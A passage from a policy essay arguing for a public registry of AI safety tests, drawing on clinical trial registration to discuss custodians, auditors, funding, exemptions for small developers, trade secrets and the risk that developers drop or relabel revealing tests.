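The 2024 proposal also differs from a trial registry in covering models rather than individual studies. Developers would register a model before releasing it, but probably after seeing its test scores. They could also group related models into a family and keep a full entry for only the most capable one, which might hide variants such as those Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

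A testing institute has more technical skill than most regulators and could hold secret test questions as well as test plans. But Britain's institute had no power to insist when Anthropic declined to submit a model. An institute would be a much stronger custodian if the law guaranteed its access to models and its right to publish.

Independent auditors could compare a registered plan with the developer's logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage auditors from ignoring missing tests. But they say that only the most thorough of their four levels of audit could rule out serious deception by a developer, and that this level is not yet feasible. Auditors therefore can't yet guarantee that a developer's list of tests is complete.

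A custodian's funding could also compromise it. New York will charge large developers a share of its office's costs, much as drug companies pay fees to the FDA. Mandatory fees are safer than voluntary payments because a developer can't stop paying when it dislikes a finding.

In medicine, several groups share the work of enforcing trial registration and reporting. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, the FDA can fine sponsors, journals can refuse papers, and researchers outside government count missing results. AI would probably need a similar division. A public archive could show how many tests each developer had registered and when the results were due. A regulator could require developers to register and report their tests, and evaluators could check the test logs. If the regulator neglected its duties, as the FDA did for years, outsiders could still use the archive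 to see which results were due.

### Objections to a mandate

Small companies may struggle with the paperwork. There is some evidence for this from clinical trials, where sponsors with few trials were much less reliable at reporting results than those with many, perhaps because they had no staff for the job. Automated reminders would help, as would a form that imports details from the developer's testing software.

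Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, but they should define "small" carefully. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would be exempt from the act's audit. The US trial law bases its exemptions on the type of study, so companies don't have to report the results of early safety trials, but even a small company has to report the results of later ones. An AI registry could similarly cover any test of a dangerous ability in a model above a certain size.

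**Trade secrets.** Drug companies must register the outcome a trial measures and the time frame, but not how they make the drug. An AI registry could likewise keep a test's prompts confidential and let developers delay reporting, as drug companies can while they seek approval. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute similarly recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details.

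Confidentiality did damage in medicine when it hid whether the law covered a trial, so an AI registry should always publish the number of tests and the dates on which results are due. Publishing these won't settle disputes over studies like METR's, where some of the evidence is itself a trade secret.

Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Registration carries the same risk, as the many vague clinical trial entries show. A registry's custodian could reduce this problem by rejecting entries that lack a model version, a scoring rule or a description of the elicitation. That would take staff and expertise, which trial registries and journals have often failed to provide.

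Even a carelessly completed registry entry has some value, because DeVito and colleagues could count overdue trials without judging whether the trials' outcomes were well chosen.

The most serious objection is that developers might avoid tests whose results they would have to publish. Experience with clinical trials offers little reassurance, because a drug company can't sell a drug without submitting evidence from trials. An AI developer in California or New York mainly has to follow a framework that it writes itself, so it could drop a revealing test or replace it with a weaker one.

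A registration rule would therefore work best with a required minimum set of tests. Even without one, a registry would show when a developer cut back on testing. If a company registered twelve tests for one model and seven for the next, critics could ask which five it had dropped and why.

Staff might also stop exploring if they had to publish every quick experiment. Lawmakers could exempt exploratory runs from advance registration, as long as developers logged them and reported any serious findings. But a developer that disliked a result could then relabel the test as exploratory, so an auditor would need to check that staff had chosen the label before seeing the score.
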